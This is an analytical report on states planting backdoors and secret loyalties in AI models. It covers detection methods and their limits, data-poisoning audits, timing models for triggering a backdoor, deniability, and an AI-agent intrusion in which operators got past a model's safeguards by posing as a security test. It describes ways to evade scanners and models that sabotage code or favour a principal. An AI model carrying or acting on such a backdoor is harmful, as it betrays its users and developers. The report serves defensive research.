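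These conditions favoured the investigator, which knew there was something to find. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a current model would presumably do better. Human auditors have also had some success. In an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four teams uncovered a model's hidden objective, but in another, auditors without access to the models' internals failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

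### Scanning the model's internals

A developer has the model's weights, so it can inspect them for a backdoor as well as talk to the model. IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, has studied this kind of inspection since 2019 through its TrojAI programme. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes two main approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, which is fast but works much less well on large models. The other works backwards to find an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes far more computing power but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions.

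Reese and colleagues consider traditional backdoor detection computationally infeasible for language models because the models accept so many possible inputs. They also found that models can develop "natural" trojans, which are exploitable weaknesses that nobody planted. A developer that finds a suspicious trigger therefore still has to work out whether someone planted it.

Less than two weeks after the date of that report, researchers at Microsoft published a way to narrow the search. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them and can be made to leak them. The researchers' scanner collects the leaked text, picks out suspicious fragments and checks whether each one changes the model's internal activity in the way a trigger does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*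 (2026) adds that part of a trigger phrase is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover all of it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also recovered a working trigger from most of six models that wrote insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of them. But the 88% detection rate is impressive. If a backdoor had only a 12% chance of escaping a developer's scan, and the other seven conditions stayed at 70% each, the state's chance of success would fall from 6% to 1%.

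That would be a serious problem for a state, because the backdoor it can plant most reliably is one that gives a fixed response to a fixed trigger. The scanner is less dependable when the outputs vary, and Microsoft advises against treating it as a complete defence. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poison, and Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had planted themselves.

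Their own method needs no memorisation. They take a clean model and train it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts don't include the trigger, the clean model never learns the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for the prompts where the models still differ. Prompts merely related to the trigger also stand out, which gives an auditor a clue to what it is. In one test, a model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user was obsessively keen on Harry Potter, and prompts about the books ranked among those with the largest differences.

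The test closest to a state's interests gave a weaker signal. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to favour redistributing wealth, but only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant prompts fill the top ten places, the method scored 0.32, compared with 0.74 in the Harry Potter test and 0.02 expected by chance. That would probably still help an auditor who read the list carefully. A frontier developer would also need a clean model similar enough to its newest one. The obvious candidate is its previous model, but the same intruder may have had access to that too.

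An attacker who knows how a scan works can sometimes defeat it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger from the weights alone in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in small models. When the attacker adapted to the method, it identified part of the trigger in 0 of 16 cases, and the backdoor was no weaker. Haselhorst and colleagues ran a similar test on their own method and found that the attacker could hide only by weakening the planted behaviour. However, they tried only one natural attack, and a state with time and money would try many.

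The nearest thing to a public test at realistic scale was a contest that the trading firm Jane Street ran in 2026. According to one contestant's account, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the firm planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Contestants got the full weights, a way to read the models' internal activity, and a small model to practise on. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another contestant, reports that about 15 people solved the practice model and three solved one of the large ones, but nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

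Those contestants knew that every model had a backdoor, which a developer wouldn't know, but they had far less time, money and knowledge of the models' training than a developer would. The practice model is a warning to attackers that a trigger can turn out broader than intended. Jane Street meant the backdoor to respond to the first 15 digits of pi, but it often went off when somebody just mentioned pi, even though Jane Street presumably tested it carefully.

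### Checking the training data

Lamerton and Roger had better results when they examined the data instead of the model. They drew 100 random conversations from each of the three diluted training sets and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how worrying each one was, from 1 to 5. The table shows how many of the conversations rated 5 came from the poison.

| Share of the data that was poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
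|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A cheap model that had not been told what to look for found poisoned training data every time. Lamerton and Roger point out that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, and an investigator who reads it will probably learn who the principal is. The politician's name was the one fact that helped people question the model, so checking the data also makes the other audits more useful.

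The result is less reassuring at a realistic scale. In each sample, the monitor gave the top rating to two of about 90 harmless conversations, a false-alarm rate of roughly 2%. In Souly and colleagues' largest model, poison made up fewer than two parts in a million of the training data. At those rates, a developer would have to read about 20,000 harmless documents for every one or two poisoned ones it might find. The developer could instead delete everything the monitor flagged, but the monitor seems to have missed more than half of the poison. At the highest dose, a sample of 100 conversations should have contained about twelve poisoned ones, and the monitor flagged five.

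The poisoned conversations were also easy to recognise because they openly encouraged violence to benefit a politician. Poison that teaches a subtle coding flaw would look much more like ordinary bad code. Lamerton and Roger accept that an attacker could write data that evades this kind of monitoring, as Draganov and colleagues did.

Data checks are most promising where an insider has to add thousands of fairly explicit examples to a modest post-training set, which is roughly what it took to plant the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. Data checks are weakest against a few hundred bland documents scattered across the web, but those could at best plant something simple.

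### Are secret loyalties easier to catch than accidents?

Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, meaning harmful aims that a model picks up in training without anyone intending it. One reason is that a loyalty needs a principal, and few are plausible. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority candidates, such as senior officials in rival states and the heads of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 if all technical insiders are included. Auditors can test for loyalty to each candidate.

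Lamerton and Roger's results partly support this. Suppose an auditor had asked each of their three main models 30 direct questions about each of 25 names, for a total of only 750 answers per model. When the questions named the right politician, three to five of the 30 answers revealed the loyalty, and the untouched models produced no false hits that survived a check by hand. The auditor would have caught all three models. The same approach would have produced a single hit in each of two diluted models and none in the third.

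A more thorough auditor would test each name under many possible activating conditions. With 20 automated conversations for every combination of 25 names and 100 conditions, the test would take 50,000 conversations. A frontier developer could surely afford that, although Lamerton and Roger consider brute force of this kind prohibitively expensive. The developer would have more trouble thinking of the right condition to test.

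A short list of possible principals doesn't help if the backdoor has no principal. A model that runs a fixed command or writes a flaw into certain code isn't loyal to anybody, and questions about Russia or China won't reveal who planned to use the flaw. A state can plant such behaviour more reliably than a loyalty, so Banerjee's argument is weakest for the attacks that are most feasible now.

Banerjee also expects that a loyalty in one developer's model will be missing from its rivals' models, because a single attacker is unlikely to get inside every company. Customers can then have several models check each other's work. This is probably Banerjee's most useful suggestion against a state, because a second model can reject flawed code even if nobody has detected the backdoor or can tell whether the flaw was deliberate.

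The checking model must be good enough to see the flaws and must catch nearly all of them, since the state may need only one. Developers' models may also have more in common than Banerjee assumes. An outsider's poisoned data sits on public websites that several companies collect, and companies that train on each other's outputs can pass some behaviours along. Banerjee also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the rest, which would leave no comparable rival to check its work.

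Defenders can also practise by planting loyalties in their own models, studying what the tampering leaves behind and looking for the same signs in other models, as Banerjee suggests. This is harder to do for accidental misalignment, because there is no attacker's procedure to copy. But Banerjee calls it a weak claim, and Sheshadri and colleagues' results show why. Tools that worked well on models trained in one way often did worse than no tool on models trained in another. A defender who practised on the wrong kind of tampering could gain false confidence.

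Two of Banerjee's reasons apply mainly to insiders. The first is that an attacker will probably use the developer's own AI researchers to plant a loyalty and will have to instruct them in plain language, so the company can monitor what its staff ask for. This may work well against a rogue employee in a few years, but someone who poisons public data never gives such instructions. The second is that a company only has to catch each attacker once, because it can then fire or prosecute them. Banerjee concedes that this is less true of states, which can recruit someone else.

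### XZ Utils: a long operation undone by chance

In 2024 an unknown attacker came close to putting a backdoor into a large share of the world's Linux servers through XZ Utils, a free data-compression program that many versions of Linux include. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the operation back to October 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending the project small, harmless improvements. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed the tired volunteer maintainer to accept help. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

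Jia Tan waited another fourteen months before adding the backdoor, which would have let the attacker run commands on affected machines without logging in. It came out in a new version of XZ Utils on 24 February 2024. Less than five weeks later, the engineer Andres Freund exposed it. Freund, who said he was not a security expert, had investigated because remote logins on a test system were using too much computing power, and attempts that normally took 0.3 seconds were taking 0.8 (Freund 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*).

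Only a few versions of Linux had adopted the altered program by then, most of them pre-release. The blog post *XZ Utils Backdoor* calls the discovery "pretty much" accidental and says it came weeks before Debian and Red Hat would have included the code. The operation had already met the conditions that look hardest, since the code had got past the maintainer, worked, and was on its way to the targets. It failed because the code caused a half-second delay that someone was curious enough to investigate.

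Early in March, testers began to see errors caused by the backdoor. Linux developers discuss such problems in public, so the attacker, Jia Tan, could read about them and released a repaired version on 9 March. Someone poisoning a model from outside probably couldn't fix a mistake this way, because a developer that notices something odd in an unreleased model doesn't usually make it public.

A poisoned model might be harder to catch by luck, however, because a behaviour planted in its weights doesn't have to slow anything down, and people expect AI models to do strange things now and then. Once Freund raised the alarm, other engineers could read the malicious code and start working out what it did, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. The XZ Utils backdoor is famous because it failed, so we can't infer from it how often such operations succeed.

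The xz backdoor might have failed even if Freund had not found it. On 29 February, a Linux developer who was trimming unnecessary connections between programs proposed removing the one that the backdoor relied on, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* concludes that the change would apparently have defeated the attack, and reports speculation that the attacker knew it was coming and hurried. AI developers constantly change their data, training methods and products for reasons unrelated to security, and any of those changes could disable a backdoor that nobody had noticed.

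## How long can a state wait before using it?

A backdoor can stop working even if nobody finds it, so a state can't keep one indefinitely. The model may be out of service by the time a crisis comes. But if the state triggers the backdoor earlier over something minor, the developer may notice and remove it before the crisis.

A state can choose how long to wait only if it controls the trigger. The coding agent in the 2028 scenario writes flaws whenever it recognises an American project, so it starts on the day of its release and the state can't save it for a war. A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase does nothing until the state gets the phrase to the model. If the trigger is a date, as in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment, the state has to choose the date before training.

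### A model of when to strike

Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), worked out when a state should use a secret way into a rival's computers, given that using it may give it away. They mainly had software flaws in mind, but the reasoning also fits a backdoor. Their model has six quantities:

- The stakes, s, are what the state would gain by using the backdoor this year. The state knows this year's stakes and how common each level is, but not when the next big occasion will come.
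- The threshold, T, is the lowest level of stakes at which the state will use the backdoor.
- The average gain, G(T), is the average of the stakes in the years when they reach the threshold.
- The discount factor, w, is what one unit of gain next year is worth to the state today.
- Persistence, P, is the chance that the backdoor still works next year if the state leaves it alone.
- Stealth, S, is the chance that it still works next year if the state uses it now.

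Let V be the value of the backdoor to the state. In a year when the stakes reach the threshold, the state gains G(T) on average, and what remains of the backdoor is worth wSV. In any other year it gains nothing, and the backdoor is worth wPV. Weighting each case by its probability gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

Solving for V gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) w(P − S)]

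The numerator is the average gain per year while the backdoor lasts. The denominator is larger, and V smaller, if the backdoor is likely to expire unused or to be exposed when used. The state picks the threshold that maximizes V.

Axelrod and Iliev point out that the stakes in the most important international events are far higher than in typical ones. To reflect this, suppose that each year's stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Let w be 0.9, and suppose that using the backdoor halves its chance of surviving the year, so S = P/2. With a persistence of 0.8 and a threshold of 8, the state acts in half of all years and gains 18.7 on average when it does. V is then (0.5 × 18.7) / (0.28 + 0.18), or about 20.3. The table compares this with other thresholds and with a much less persistent backdoor.

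| The state uses the backdoor when the stakes are at least | Value if P = 0.8 | Value if P = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (every year) | 16.4 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 17.8 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 19.2 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 20.3 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 20.0 | 10.3 |
| 32 | 15.7 | 7.1 |

At a persistence of 0.8, the best threshold is 8, and waiting for stakes that high makes the backdoor worth almost a quarter more than using it every year. At a persistence of 0.3, the best threshold is only 2, and waiting adds about 1%. A state that saves this second backdoor for stakes of 32 loses over 40% of its value and has only a 22% chance of ever using it. Most of that 22% is the chance that stakes that high arise in the first year.

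If models are soon replaced, saving a backdoor for a crisis is much less useful. Greater stealth also favours early use, because the state can expect to use the backdoor again.

### How long do models stay in service?

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and a similar list from OpenAI give the dates on which each company withdraws models from customers who build software on them. The figures below measure the time from the date in each model's technical name, which is close to its release date, to its withdrawal.

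| Model | Start | Withdrawal | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 |

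Ordinary users lose access much sooner. OpenAI removed the main versions of GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, six months after their release (OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 was available there for only four months.

It is too early to know how long the models of 2026 will last. Anthropic has tentatively said that it won't retire Claude Fable 5.2 before November 2027, a year after its release. But customers can switch to a newer model before then. Anthropic's dates imply that it released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, or roughly one every two months. A backdoor in one of them may therefore lose many of its best targets long before the model is retired.

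Some organisations keep old models for longer. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to run a model after its general shutdown, and Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host. Large organisations that are reluctant to change their software are likely buyers of such arrangements, and may also be good targets for a spy. Open-weight models can be run for as long as anyone wants.

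For most closed models, though, a backdoor has a good chance of lasting one year and very little chance of lasting two. Axelrod and Iliev's formula doesn't capture this well, because it assumes the same persistence every year, whereas a state can learn a model's retirement date in advance from public announcements. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice and Anthropic at least 60 days.

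A known end date changes the best plan. Suppose a model has exactly four quarters left, the backdoor will work only once, and each quarter's stakes are again equally likely to be any of the six numbers. Ignoring discounting and the risk of discovery, the state should use the backdoor in the last quarter whatever the stakes, because it is about to become worthless. That yields 10.5 on average. In the two quarters before that, the state should use it only if the stakes are 16 or 32, and in the first quarter only if they are 32. This plan yields about 20.3 on average, almost twice as much as using the backdoor immediately whatever the stakes. Some waiting can therefore be worthwhile even with a short-lived model, but only if important occasions come up every few months.

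### Could the poison outlast the model?

A state can keep waiting after a developer replaces a model if the new model has the same backdoor. This could happen because developers may reuse training data, and a poisoned web page can stay online for years. Suppose a developer replaces its model after a year, and there is a 90% chance that nobody finds the backdoor in that time. If the new model has a one-in-three chance of having the backdoor too, persistence is 0.3. If the chance is 90%, persistence is about 0.8. The two columns of the earlier table could therefore describe the same backdoor under different assumptions about reused data.

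The published poisoning experiments mostly follow one model at a time, so they don't show whether poisoned documents would still work when the developer reuses them to train the next model. If a fixed number of documents is enough, as Souly and colleagues found for simple backdoors, the old poison should still work after the developer adds more clean text, but otherwise the added text would dilute it.

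Banerjee reports one suggestive case, in which a short command containing the name of the jailbreak author Pliny removed the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4. Banerjee thinks this happened because xAI had trained the model on posts from the social network X, where Pliny's jailbreaks were common. DeepSeek R1 had responded to Pliny's name about six months earlier. If training data explains both cases, one person's public writing affected two companies' models without anyone planting it twice. But the evidence for that explanation is no stronger for Grok than for R1, and Banerjee doesn't think Pliny intended it.

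A state could also keep supplying new material. The roughly 150 websites in Russia's Pravda network have published millions of articles designed for AI companies' web crawlers. Banerjee found no good evidence that these articles have entered training data and changed how models behave. Chatbots sometimes cite the sites, but they find them through web search, mostly on subjects that better sources don't cover.

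A backdoored agent might also generate poisoned training data for later models, as Banerjee suggests, but it would face much the same obstacles as a loyal model would in passing on its loyalty.

A state that keeps its poison in the training data also leaves evidence there. Banerjee points out that a developer with a trustworthy record of its training data can run the whole dataset back through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. This would be expensive, and the developer might need to know what misbehaviour to look for. But it can do this years later with better tools, and may then find the backdoors in several models at once.

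### Stuxnet: a reason to act quickly

Stuxnet was malicious software that infected the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Many analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges by speeding them up in short bursts, while the control panel showed nothing unusual. According to Axelrod and Iliev, it temporarily disabled 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges and escaped detection for 17 months. They think it delayed Iran's programme by about six months.

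Axelrod and Iliev judge that Stuxnet had low persistence because it depended on four software flaws that the manufacturers didn't yet know about. If each flaw had an 80% chance of remaining unrepaired for a year, the chance that all four would remain unrepaired was only 41%. Stuxnet was carefully disguised, so its stealth was comparatively good. The stakes were also high, because delaying Iran was worth much more before it could make a nuclear weapon than afterwards. In the model, all three are reasons to use Stuxnet as soon as possible, which is apparently what its makers did.

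*Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, a later critique by Paulson and Griffin, quantifies this judgement, giving Stuxnet a persistence of 0.2 and a stealth of 0.8. With those figures and the same stakes of 1 to 32, Axelrod and Iliev's equation gives Stuxnet a value of 37.5 to a state that uses it at every opportunity and only 7.3 to one that waits for stakes of 32.

Using a weapon could make it more likely to survive. One explanation is that Stuxnet needed the software flaws it exploited mainly to get in and spread, so repairing them wouldn't necessarily remove it from target computers it had already infected.

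A backdoored coding model could work the same way. If it writes a flaw into a bank's software, the flaw can remain after the developer retires the model. The state could use the model early and save the flaws for later, much as some states keep footholds in infrastructure for wartime. Ordinary flaws can last a long time. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that, over three years, other researchers independently rediscovered only 3% to 5% of the flaws in Chrome and Firefox.

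That evidence is more than a decade old, and AI systems now help to search for flaws. Axelrod and Iliev's model predicts that as people search harder, unused flaws will become less persistent, and their owners will use them sooner and when less is at stake. Defenders are also under pressure to repair known flaws faster. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) notes that in June the US cybersecurity agency CISA cut the time allowed for repairing the highest-risk flaws to three days. A state that plants flaws through an AI model shouldn't count on all of them still being there in five years.

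### What the timing model leaves out

Axelrod and Iliev assume that this year's stakes don't help predict next year's. Real crises often build up over months, so a state may have some warning that waiting will be worthwhile. They acknowledge this limitation, and also that their model doesn't include a defender who responds to the attacker.

Paulson and Griffin object that the stakes are too vague to measure, since politicians in a tense situation tend to regard everything as high stakes. They also object that the model has no explicit place for the harm that discovery does to the attacker. Axelrod and Iliev do say that the gain should include such harm, but their worked examples leave it out. In Paulson and Griffin's version, a weapon that the state deploys in year τ is worth:

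V(τ) = (wP)^τ G(τ) + Σ w^t [S^(t−τ) G(t) + (1 − S^(t−τ)) L(t)]

The sum covers every year t after τ. G(t) is the expected gain in year t, and L(t), which is negative, is the expected loss that year if someone has discovered the weapon. If gains and losses stay the same or shrink steadily, the state should deploy the weapon at once or never.

If discovery causes lasting losses, a state may do best never to use the backdoor. Suppose a backdoor brings the same gain every year until someone discovers it, and a fixed loss every year after that. With a stealth of 0.4 and a discount factor of 0.9, the state should never use it if the yearly loss is more than about 19% of the yearly gain. The threshold is this low because the gains usually end early and the losses then continue forever.

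Their equation reduces the first year's gain to account for the chance that the weapon has expired before deployment, but counts all later gains and losses in full, which can make late deployment look better than it is. Correcting this error doesn't affect the now-or-never rule.

Paulson and Griffin also simulated gains that rise or fall at random. In their example, waiting until the last of ten periods was best when the changes were small, and acting after about one period was best when they were large. But they chose the best moment for each simulation after seeing how it turned out, which a government can't do. With their Stuxnet figures, immediate use was always best when the changes were small, but only about 35% of the time when they were larger.

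Even the basic probabilities, such as how long a hidden backdoor will last, are hard for a state to estimate. Such estimates can be wrong even where there is more evidence, as with rare earths. In 2010 China cut off exports of rare earths to Japan, which needed them for electronics, during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. Axelrod and Iliev thought China had wasted leverage it could use only once, because importers would now develop other supplies. In 2025 China restricted rare-earth exports again, and foreign carmakers quickly ran short.

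### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that a state can seldom collect the gain from a secret operation whenever it chooses, although the timing model assumes it can. Secret operations exploit a system that someone else designed and controls, which makes it hard to achieve speed, intensity and control together. Speed is the time from the start of the operation to its effects. Intensity combines how badly the operation hurts each target with how many targets it hits. Control is the attacker's command of the system and of what happens through it. Gaining more of one usually means losing some of the others.

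An attacker who hurries has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. Hitting more targets gives more people a chance to notice, and an attacker who wants precise effects needs longer to prepare and usually has to attempt less. Stuxnet's effects were intense and fairly well controlled, but it took about five years to develop. Even then, it spread far beyond Natanz, and a Belarusian security firm found it elsewhere.

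Maschmeyer tested the argument on five operations that he attributes to hackers working for Russia against Ukraine.

| Operation | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Staff restored the systems from backups within 20 hours, before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | About 230,000 people lost electricity for up to six hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv lost electricity for 75 minutes |
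| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | It disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine and reached 65 countries |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | It hit about 200 targets, most of them in Russia |

The 2016 attack could in theory have damaged equipment and caused outages lasting days. It failed partly because the hackers had missed that the control system reversed network addresses, so it could not interpret their commands. After more than two years of work, they caused a shorter blackout than they had the year before.

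NotPetya came closest to a strategic success. Hackers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, a popular Ukrainian accounting program, and hid malicious code in an update. The code spread by itself and destroyed the data on the computers it reached. Maschmeyer puts the damage at about 0.5% of Ukraine's GDP in 2017. But the code also hit Rosneft, Russia's state-owned oil company, and the United States responded with sanctions and later criminal charges. Ukraine kept moving towards the European Union, which Russia had wanted to prevent.

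Maschmeyer's reasoning is more convincing than the pattern in his five cases. The 31 months he counts for the 2016 attack include the 19 he counts for the 2015 attack, so the two figures aren't independent. He rates BadRabbit as well controlled, though 65% of its victims were in Russia. The same hacking group carried out at least four of the five operations, so some of the failures may reflect that group's habits.

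### Does the trilemma apply to a backdoored model?

Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, accepts that there are trade-offs between speed, scale and control but thinks Maschmeyer's conclusion is too gloomy. Wartime bomber commanders also had to balance all three, so the problem isn't unique to secret operations. Healey would add secrecy as a fourth factor, since some attackers care about it much more than others. He also says that judging operations one at a time misses what many of them achieve together.

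Healey's most relevant objection concerns attacks that reach many victims through one weak point, like the SolarWinds operation. He thinks this kind of attack has the most potential to harm a whole country. A backdoor in a popular AI model would be this kind of attack.

Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replies that a large scale isn't the same as a large benefit. The more systems an operation affects, the less the attacker can predict what will happen. He doesn't count secrecy as a fourth quantity because he treats it as something an operation needs to work at all. He also says his theory covers operations that disrupt or manipulate systems, whereas SolarWinds was espionage.

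Whether a state wants to spy or to cause damage matters a good deal for backdoors. The SolarWinds hackers could reach many systems and still control the operation because they only wanted to read data, and a backdoor that quietly passes information to a state might allow the same. A backdoor meant to damage systems is closer to NotPetya, because the state that planted it has to predict how thousands of unfamiliar systems will react.

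A well-made trigger would still give the state more control than NotPetya's makers had. Their code spread automatically, while a backdoored model normally affects only its users, and a secret phrase can limit the effects to a few of them. As Maschmeyer would expect, more control means reaching fewer targets. The state could also lose control if the model misfires, or if AI agents pass the trigger to each other. Banerjee imagines millions of agents built on the same model, where one triggered agent sends the phrase to others in ordinary messages and they send it on. The trigger would then spread like a computer worm, and the state might be unable to stop it.

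The backdoor's clearest weakness is that it is slow to put in place, because a state can do little to hurry a developer's next training run or release. A state that starts preparing when a crisis begins will almost certainly be too late.

Healey and Maschmeyer also disagree about whether AI will change the balance. In 2021, Maschmeyer expected AI to help attackers direct large operations and help defenders detect them. Healey doubts that both sides will benefit equally, because few organisations can afford the best defences. AI may well shorten the time a hacker spends studying a target, but a poisoner still has to wait for the next training run.

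Maschmeyer thinks secret operations are best suited to long, low-stakes competition. His original article makes an exception for nuclear-armed rivals that expect to fight eventually, such as the United States and China, because the alternatives are so dangerous. But a long competition would span many AI models, so the state would need either a backdoor that carries over from one model to the next or a steady supply of new ones. If the state has only one short-lived backdoor, the timing model and Maschmeyer's argument both favour using it early for modest goals over saving it for a single decisive attack.

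### Stolen weights don't have to wait

A state can start using stolen weights as soon as it has the chips and software to run them. If it runs its copy in private, the developer learns nothing from each use, so the state has no reason to ration its use. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, stealth equals persistence. The second term of the denominator is then zero, leaving V = Pr(s ≥ T) G(T) / (1 − wP), and the lowest threshold is always best.

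A stolen copy of the weights loses value as free models catch up. Its persistence can be treated as the share of its value that it keeps each year. If that share is one half and the stakes are the same as before, a state that uses the copy every year gets 19.1, while one that saves it for stakes of 32 gets 9.7. Waiting also reduces the state's gain here, but the loss is gradual, and the state can track it by comparing its copy with the latest free models.

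A state that steals a model can keep running it after the developer retires it. If a crisis comes three years after the theft, the stolen model will still work, although something just as good will probably be available for free. A backdoor planted at the same time will probably have been lost when the developer retired the model, unless it carried over to a successor. The state could still have access to other systems if it had already used the backdoor to get into them.

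## Could the state deny it, and what would discovery cost?

A state's operation is clandestine if the victim doesn't realise that anyone has acted, and covert if the victim can tell that someone caused the damage but not who. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) uses this distinction to explain why some sabotage works only while the victim mistakes it for bad luck or incompetence.

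A backdoor has to start out hidden, because a developer that knows about it will remove it. Maschmeyer (2022) makes much the same point about hacking in general in *Infiltrate, Exploit, Manipulate*. Once the victim finds the backdoor, the state can only deny responsibility for it.

A state that steals the weights unnoticed and runs them only on a closed network may never have to deny anything, but a backdoor stays in the developer's model, where somebody may find it years later.

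### Why a backdoor might be deniable

Anyone can post text or code on the public web under a false name. A trained model contains no record of which documents taught it which behaviour, and Banerjee and Aarne note that poisoned data may leave "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished system. Investigators would have to go back to the training data, most of which was written by people the developer has never identified. Even a long public record of an attacker's activity may not reveal who they are, and apparently nobody has publicly identified the XZ Utils attacker.

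The state can also offer innocent explanations. AI models often write insecure code by accident. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek R1 wrote worse code for groups Beijing dislikes, but thought this was probably unintentional. Sabotage is also easy to explain away because training is unpredictable, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

This cover wears thin once victims expect sabotage, as Vićić and colleagues show with a mathematical model. A simpler example gives the idea. Suppose a developer is 70% confident that a new training method is sound. Sound methods fail in 20% of training runs and unsound ones in 80%. A sabotaged run fails 80% of the time whatever the method. The developer then sees a run fail:

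| Chance the developer gives to sabotage before the run | Confidence in the method after the failure |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 100% | 70% |

If a developer is certain that sabotage caused a failure, the failure gives it no reason to abandon its method. In Vićić and colleagues' model, the saboteur can end up having to continue attacks that gain it nothing, because stopping would make the rival more confident. A state therefore has good reason to hide its ability to tamper with models. The first public case would also make every later one harder to pass off as an accident.

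### Why it might not be

If an auditor discovers that a model is secretly helping a state such as Russia, that state is the obvious suspect. Russia could reply that the model picked up the preference by accident, as xAI said when Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's opinions. But that would be hard to believe if the model also concealed what it was doing.

A fixed backdoor needn't favour anyone openly, but its trigger and payload are still evidence of who planted it. A trigger that responds to the code of American defence contractors suggests an interest in American defence, and a payload that contacts a server gives investigators an address to trace. A hacker can often delete the logs of a break-in before leaving, but someone who has poisoned a model can't remove the evidence from the copies of its weights and training data that the developer has kept.

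An insider is easier to trace than an anonymous author. If the developer knows when the poisoned examples entered a dataset, it can list the employees who had access and investigate them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and auditable records of where data came from, which would help trace an insider as well as prevent an attack. In the earlier example, an insider roughly tripled the chance of reaching one particular target, so a state may have to give up some deniability to get a backdoor that works. Catching the employee doesn't necessarily identify the state, but an employee facing prison has good reason to cooperate with investigators.

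The victim can retaliate without meeting a court's standard of proof. A government can expel diplomats or impose sanctions because its intelligence agencies are fairly confident, and it can keep the evidence secret. The accused state may face these penalties even if it continues to deny everything.

### Planting evidence against someone else

At the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, malware disrupted the opening ceremony's computer systems. It contained traces of a North Korean hacking group's work, but researchers at the security firm Kaspersky found that those traces were forged. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

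AI may make such forgeries better. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to be able to mimic other countries' communication patterns, coding styles and ways of operating. A state could also put the false evidence in the model itself, for instance by giving an American model a detectable bias toward China while hiding the state's own backdoor better. The decoy would be much easier to make than a real loyalty, since it only has to be found.

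But a decoy that is easy to find may lead the developer to search the whole model and find the real backdoor. It also gives the state a second country to fear if the forgery is discovered.

The possibility of a false flag helps guilty states too. China could say that anyone trying to frame it would make the model loyal to China. This excuse is more plausible the more common false flags are. If one backdoor in ten framed an innocent country, the obvious suspect would still be guilty nine times out of ten. That would probably be enough for sanctions, but hopefully not for a military strike.

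### What changes when AI agents do the hacking?

A backdoor often only gives access to a system, and someone still has to use that access to steal or damage something. Investigators have often identified hackers at this stage from their tools and habits. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that AI is making this harder, at least when the attackers use Chinese models. The companies behind those models don't report criminal misuse, so outsiders lose a source of warnings.

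Lee's main example is an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The operators got past the model's safeguards by describing the attack as an authorised security test. Dream Security, the Israeli company that discovered the attack, couldn't tell which model the operators had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but did not name a culprit.

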